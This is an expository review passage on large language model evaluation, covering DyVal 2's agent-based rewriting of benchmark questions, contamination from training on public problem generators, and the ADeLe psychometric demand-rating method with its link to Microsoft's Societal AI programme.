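DyVal works best on problems with a formal structure, which most benchmark questions about law, medicine or history lack. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 turn one arithmetic tree into a story about crates in a warehouse, but left the idea for later because they could not easily check that such stories were correct. The method in *Meta Semantic Template for Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) rephrases existing sentences instead.

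*Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, introduced DyVal 2, the group's fuller answer to the problem. One copy of GPT-4-Turbo, the "probing agent", rewrites a benchmark question. A second copy, the "judge agent", compares the two versions. If it rejects the rewrite, the first copy tries again.

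The rewriting follows five principles, grouped under three abilities from psychometrics. For language understanding, the probing agent rephrases the question and the answer options, and a program shuffles the options. For problem solving, the agent adds related but unnecessary context. For domain knowledge, it adds a fifth option that is plausible but wrong. The mathematics benchmark GSM8K and the reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard have no answer options, so for these the agent only rephrased questions and added context.

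| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo, original | GPT-4-Turbo, rewritten | Drop across six models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.4% | 68.9% | 4.0 to 15.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.2% | 84.7% | 9.4 to 14.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.2% | 88.5% | 1.4 to 14.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (three tasks) | 88.5% | 87.8% | 0.3 to 12.9 |

All six models did worse on all four benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues read this as a sign of memorisation, but the rewritten questions are also harder. An extra wrong option gives a model another way to fail, and irrelevant context can mislead a model that has never seen the original. Chen and colleagues say that dynamic benchmarks in general must keep difficulty stable, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a drop in scores comes from contamination or from harder questions.

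One small experiment tested whether rewriting alone made questions harder. Experts wrote 30 new reasoning questions, and GPT-4 scored 60% both before and after rewriting. This is the right comparison, but 30 questions are too few to detect small drops. GPT-4-Turbo dropped 6.7 points on GSM8K, which would be two questions out of 30, and less than one point on BIG-Bench Hard. The result does little to explain the much larger drop on MMLU, where the rewriting also changed the answer options.

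Rewriting can also change the correct answer. Thirty people checked 1,800 rewritten questions and judged that 94% were equivalent to the originals and that the original answer was still correct for 97%. Errors at that rate could lower a score by about three points, so they can't explain all of GPT-4-Turbo's fall on MMLU, but they matter more for smaller drops. The judge agent's loose instructions could also let such errors through. It is instructed to check whether a rephrased question tests the same concept as the original, but "3 + 5" and "3 + 6" test the same concept and have different answers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites strayed from the original meaning.

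The quality of the rewriting depends heavily on the model that does it. When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro as the probing agent, it often distorted the questions, and GPT-4-Turbo did not reliably detect this. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) later checked 50 paraphrases from each of three models and found that GPT-OSS 20B preserved the meaning in 96% of cases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%.

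*CleanScore* (2026) adds a check that does not depend on a reader's judgement. If a rewrite is faulty or harder than the original, several models should get it wrong. On GSM8K this happened with four questions, close to the 3.4 expected by chance. On ARC it happened with three, compared with an expected 0.7, although reading those three showed that the rewrites had kept the information and the correct answer.

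DyVal 2 also compares the three abilities. Across models, scores on the three sets of rewritten questions had correlations of about 0.99, and the link was stronger in larger models. Zhu and colleagues call this a "Matthew effect", after the saying that the rich get richer. High correlations are to be expected, because all three sets come from the same original questions, and a model that knows the original answer has an advantage in each. The evidence for the effect of size comes from eight models in three rough groups, and the developers of the three models in the top group have not published those models' sizes. The pattern is interesting, but the evidence is too thin to support a claim about how intelligence develops in models.

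Newer models' scores fall less under this kind of rewriting, at least in medicine. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied DyVal 2 to Chinese diagnostic questions in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, GPT-5's score fell from 73.8 to 70.7. Their own method, which adds misleading self-diagnoses and describes symptoms as patients do, lowered it to 67.7. They call DyVal 2's changes superficial because the clinical problem stays the same. That criticism is fair if DyVal 2 is used to test medical skill, but a test for memorisation has to keep the problem the same.

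### When models train on the generator

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for dynamic benchmarks: correct answers, scale at low cost, little overlap between generated sets, stable difficulty, variety, and a process that people can inspect. They find that DyVal meets all six at least partly. But *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) argues that the accuracy of most dynamically generated data is hard to verify. This criticism applies more to DyVal 2, which relies on a model's judgement, than to DyVal, which calculates each answer with a program.

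A more serious weakness is that anyone can train a model on the output of a public generator, which Chen and colleagues call "in-distribution contamination". In the DyVal experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on generated abductive and reachability problems from levels D1 to D3, then tested it on D4 questions it had never seen. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 85% on abductive logic and from 50% to 97% on reachability. The model had learned how to handle questions of that form.

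This training seems to have taught a skill and not just a set of answers. After training on all seven tasks with the working shown, Llama 2-13B also improved on six existing benchmarks, including GSM8K and a test of dynamic programming, which the training did not cover. Unseen questions rule out memorised answers, but two models with the same DyVal score may still differ greatly in general ability if only one has trained on DyVal.

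Such practice has since become common. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 problem generators for testing and training, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other areas. Each comes with a program that checks answers, so a model can try a problem, receive a reward for a correct answer and adjust. *TRON* (2026) describes this kind of training as a central method for improving reasoning, and lists SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE as similar sources of problems.

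Progress on generated problems is a poor guide to how much a model will improve elsewhere. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on algorithmic puzzles, its score on algebra rose from 24% to 53%. After training on generated mathematics, it gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 0.5 on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error. Llama 3.2-3B gained only 1.1 points on MATH from similar training.

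An evaluator can still raise DyVal's difficulty or change its generator. Raising the difficulty helps if models have learned shortcuts that work only on small problems. In Reasoning Gym, for instance, OpenAI's o3-mini lost 72 points on code tasks and 34 on graph tasks between the easy and hard settings. But GPT-3.5's results on D4 show that practice on easier levels can carry over to harder ones. A new generator, kept private until the test, is a better safeguard, but someone has to design it, which brings back some of the human work that DyVal was meant to save.

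Generated questions can also be used to find where a model fails, which depends less on the questions being new. In *QuickScope*, Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown (2026) searched 4,440 DyVal settings for those that gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, reliably gets wrong with its reasoning mode off. Its error rate was above 99% on the ten hardest settings they found. The five hardest were all arithmetic trees of depth 9 or 10, which can have hundreds of leaves. Unreadable answers counted as correct, so the format problems that complicate the 2023 results cannot explain these errors.

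When Lundy and colleagues changed the search to favour failures on simple problems, it found different weaknesses. Of the 100 highest-ranked settings, 89 had a depth of only 2 or 3, and the top ten had an average error rate of 91%. A developer would probably learn more from these than from another failure on a tree of depth 10. The results provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are much larger and normally reason at length before answering.

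## From testing tasks to measuring abilities, and the link to Societal AI

DyVal can show that a small model fails on deep arithmetic trees, but that result does not predict how the model will do in a chemistry exam. Most benchmarks have the same weakness. In task-oriented evaluation, a score describes performance on one set of tasks. Construct-oriented evaluation uses answers to many items to estimate constructs, which are abilities or traits that nobody can observe directly. Logical reasoning, for example, is a construct that many tasks require.

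A task score can mislead when the task needs more than the ability in its label. OlymMATH Easy, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of science questions, are both labelled "reasoning" benchmarks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small open model that works through problems at length before answering, scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy and 59.1% on GPQA. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but its questions are hard because they also require specialist knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. A developer who trusted the label might read the lower GPQA score as weaker reasoning and try to improve the model's logic, when the model actually lacks scientific knowledge.

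### The case for psychometrics

In October 2023, Wang, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* that evaluation should move from testing tasks to measuring constructs. The first author, Xiting Wang, was then at Microsoft Research Asia. Xie supervised the work with Luning Sun of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre and Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University.

Wang and colleagues point out that people use general-purpose models for tasks that nobody listed in advance. BIG-Bench includes tasks on biology and medicine, but a doctor could still ask an AI medical assistant for something that none of them covers. Adding tasks doesn't solve this, but measuring the abilities behind performance might, because such measures predict other outcomes in people. Cognitive ability predicts school grades, for instance, and personality predicts job satisfaction. For models,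 they cite a study of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks, in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for much of the variation in performance. Unlike a task score, factors like these could also explain why a model fails.

Psychometricians also have established ways to check a test's reliability and validity. A reliable test gives consistent results when testers repeat it, change the raters or swap in equivalent questions. A valid test measures what its designers intend, so a test of numerical reasoning should not depend on vocabulary. This distinction helps interpret the prompt sensitivity that PromptRobust measured. If scores vary randomly across paraphrases of a prompt, the test is unreliable. If one kind of prompt consistently raises scores, it may have activated a second ability, which would put the test's validity in doubt.

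Wang and colleagues warn against simply giving models tests designed for people. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire makes little difference to people's answers but can substantially change a model's. Psychologists treat processing speed as a sign of intelligence in people, yet small models run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. It also isn't clear what counts as one test-taker, since a model can adopt many personas and a fine-tuned version may or may not be the same "person". They therefore recommend identifying constructs afresh, from theory or from patterns in models' results, and then checking that the new tests predict something of practical interest, such as user satisfaction.

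This objection also weakens the paper's own case, because most of its evidence that constructs predict performance comes from people. Wang and colleagues still write that if a model had excellent communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, we could confidently predict how it would perform as a general medical assistant, even in medical practices that do not exist yet. They report no experiment that supports this. John Rust goes further in *When Intelligence Left the Test* (Rust, 2026). Classical tests assume that an ability exists before the test samples it, and Rust doubts that this assumption suits systems that adapt during a conversation.

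### How ADeLe rates questions and models

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", put the proposal into practice. Zhou and colleagues published it in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. The paper's 26 authors include Jindong Wang and four of the seven people who wrote the psychometrics paper, among them Xie. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* credits the University of Cambridge with leading the study, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* names groups at Cambridge, Microsoft Research and Princeton as the project's founders.

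The method begins with 18 rubrics, which are guides for rating how much of something a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of areas such as the natural sciences or everyday life. In one well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. The puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

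The last two rubrics cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Volume reflects how long the question takes to read and complete. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require more skill at arithmetic. By this reasoning, some of the difficulty that DyVal adds by growing its trees comes from volume. Atypicality is an estimate of how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or websites, and so in training data. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options and rises to 80% when DyVal 2 adds a fifth.

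Zhou and colleagues designed the scales so that about a tenth as many people could solve a question at each level as at the level below. Roughly one person in 100 would solve a level 3 question, and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. They set these levels by judgement and left proper calibration to future work.

GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. To profile a model, the team ran it on all the questions and looked at one scale at a time. For each level of that scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and calculated the share that the model answered correctly. They then fitted a curve of this form:

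P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − d)))

Here d is the demand level, k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50%. An ability of 4.3 therefore means the model gets about half of the questions at that level right, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones.

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, based on about 3,800 questions, 62% of which it answered correctly. If an evaluator copied the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. This stability is the main advantage over an average score. The curve resembles those of item response theory, which PromptEval also uses and which estimates a question's difficulty from other test-takers' answers. ADeLe gets the difficulty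 from the rubric instead, so adding a new model doesn't change the older models' results.

### One prediction, and how well the method predicts

The DeepSeek model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, demands 2, 1 and 0 on these scales and little on the others, so the model should nearly always succeed. A typical question in OlymMATH Hard demands about 4, and sometimes 5, so the model should do much worse. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard.

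The comparison gets the direction right, but it would not have predicted the figure of 13.3%. On any single scale, this model should have slightly more than a 50% chance of answering a level 4 question correctly. The questions probably make several high demands at once, and reading the profile one scale at a time does not capture their combined effect.

To predict a model's chance of success on a question, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model, a program that averages the results of many decision trees. Its inputs are the question's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability. The model's ability profile is not an input, so an evaluator must run a new model on the rated questions before making predictions for it.

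The team compared this predictor with two others that work from the wording of the question: a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for the purpose, and a random forest that used an average of numerical codes for the words. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones, from the 2025 preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues.

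| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

Predictions from the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model's at telling successes from failures on familiar tasks, but they gained a modest lead as the questions became less familiar. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the lead on new benchmarks almost disappeared (0.710 against 0.704). The improvement in calibration was larger. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. The random forest also took 4 seconds to train on a laptop chip, against 300 hours on a graphics processor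 for the fine-tuned model, though this leaves out the work of rating the questions.

Microsoft's blog post about the paper, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is not an accuracy and was measured on familiar tasks. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks.

### What the profiles show about models and benchmarks

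The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and their accuracy on the whole set ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested modelling other minds. Among the largest Llama and DeepSeek models, extra size added little ability.

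Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether the benchmarks measure what their designers claim. They called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions had an average demand of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They called it specific if the average demand on every unrelated scale was below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. For instance, a civil service exam presented as testing logical reasoning met the sensitivity criterion for knowledge of the applied and social sciences but not for logic.

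The thresholds are a matter of choice, and they make the results look worse than they are. A set of equally difficult logic problems would fail the sensitivity criterion, which requires a range of difficulty, even though nobody could solve the problems without logic. The specificity results are more useful because they show which other abilities a low-scoring model might lack.

### Weak points in the ratings

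Everything in ADeLe depends on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people on each question, and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is conventionally considered good. But all five people had co-written the paper, so the check shows that the rubrics are clear to people who know them well. Some questions were also beyond the raters' expertise, and some must have been beyond GPT-4o's, since it answered only 34% of the Olympiad mathematics questions correctly.

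GPT-4o also screened the questions for quality, marked answers together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 models under test. Zhou and colleagues dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because the two markers did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's own answers. This filtering may help explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable model for all three predictors, including the two that never used the demand ratings. Zhou and colleagues attribute high scores on SAT questions to contamination because GPT-4o's atypicality ratings indicated that the questions were familiar, but such ratings are not evidence of what any model's training data contained.

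The choice of scales is also open to question. In the preprint, six of them predict success about as well as all 18. Zhou and colleagues keep the full set because an ability that does not separate today's models may separate later ones, as reasoning did once developers trained models to reason at length. That is a fair argument for a catalogue of abilities, but predictive success then does not confirm each scale. The earlier warning about human tests also applies, since the levels reflect how many people could solve a question. Still, models failed more often on questions with higher demands, so the scales apply to them at least roughly.

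The most practical limit is the study's age. Its newest models, o1 and the four DeepSeek models, date from December 2024 and January 2025. Microsoft's post also describes gains for GPT-5, which is not among the 15 models studied. The questions are text only. Few questions rate 5 or above, and the best models still answered many of those correctly. Ability scores above 5 are therefore extrapolations, and they depend partly on the curves' built-in assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably exceed the top of many scales. The preprint proposes a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to 10+, for the hardest questions.

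Other researchers have begun to extend the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe rubrics in studying propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. An ADeLe co-author argues for this extension in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* and expects it to help with safety testing.

### Societal AI and the place of evaluation in it

Societal AI is Microsoft Research Asia's programme for studying AI's effects on society with social scientists. Microsoft traces the programme to the lab's work on personalised recommendations nearly a decade earlier. In October 2022 the lab held a workshop for experts in computer science, psychology, sociology and law, according to Microsoft's blog post *Societal AI*. One result was Value Compass, a project that evaluates the values language models express, whereas ADeLe measures their abilities.

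The programme's white paper, *Societal AI* (Shi, Li and Xie, 2025), appeared in March 2025, the same month as the ADeLe preprint. Its aim is a "harmonious, synergistic, and resilient" integration of AI into society. Microsoft's page for the paper lists its ten research questions. The first four concern human values, fairness across cultures, safety and control, and collaboration between people and AI. The fifth is how to evaluate AI on unforeseen tasks and in new environments. The others cover interpretability, human learning and creativity, work and business, research methods in the social sciences, and regulation.

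The fifth question is close to the one Wang and colleagues raised in 2023, and Microsoft's *Societal AI* project page lists it first among the programme's lines of research. According to Microsoft's post on ADeLe, the method builds on the psychometrics paper and on Societal AI. Microsoft Research also lists an earlier ADeLe post, by Lexin Zhou and Xie, under the programme.

The link to the group's earlier tools is looser. Xie, Jindong Wang and Qinlin Zhao worked on both DyVal 2 and ADeLe, and Jindong Wang also commented on the psychometrics paper. DyVal 2 had already grouped its rewriting rules under three abilities from psychometrics, and the 2023 survey had called for evaluation that draws on psychology. The ADeLe preprint cites the survey and DyVal 2, but not PromptBench or the original DyVal. The main reference list of the *Nature* version includes none of the four, though it does include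 the psychometrics paper and Value Compass. ADeLe and the earlier work both reflect a distrust of fixed benchmarks, but ADeLe does not continue the earlier methods. It takes its questions from existing public benchmarks, which DyVal was designed to replace.

Elsewhere in Microsoft Research, Hanna Wallach and colleagues took a related position in 2025, arguing that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem, so evaluators should settle what a concept means before choosing a test for it. Their argument covers models' behaviour and effects on society as well as their abilities. ADeLe's published rubrics meet this requirement for abilities such as quantitative reasoning, because anyone can read the definition of each level and dispute it. Fairness and harm are harder cases because people disagree about what the words mean, and high agreement between GPT-4o and five authors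 would not resolve that disagreement.
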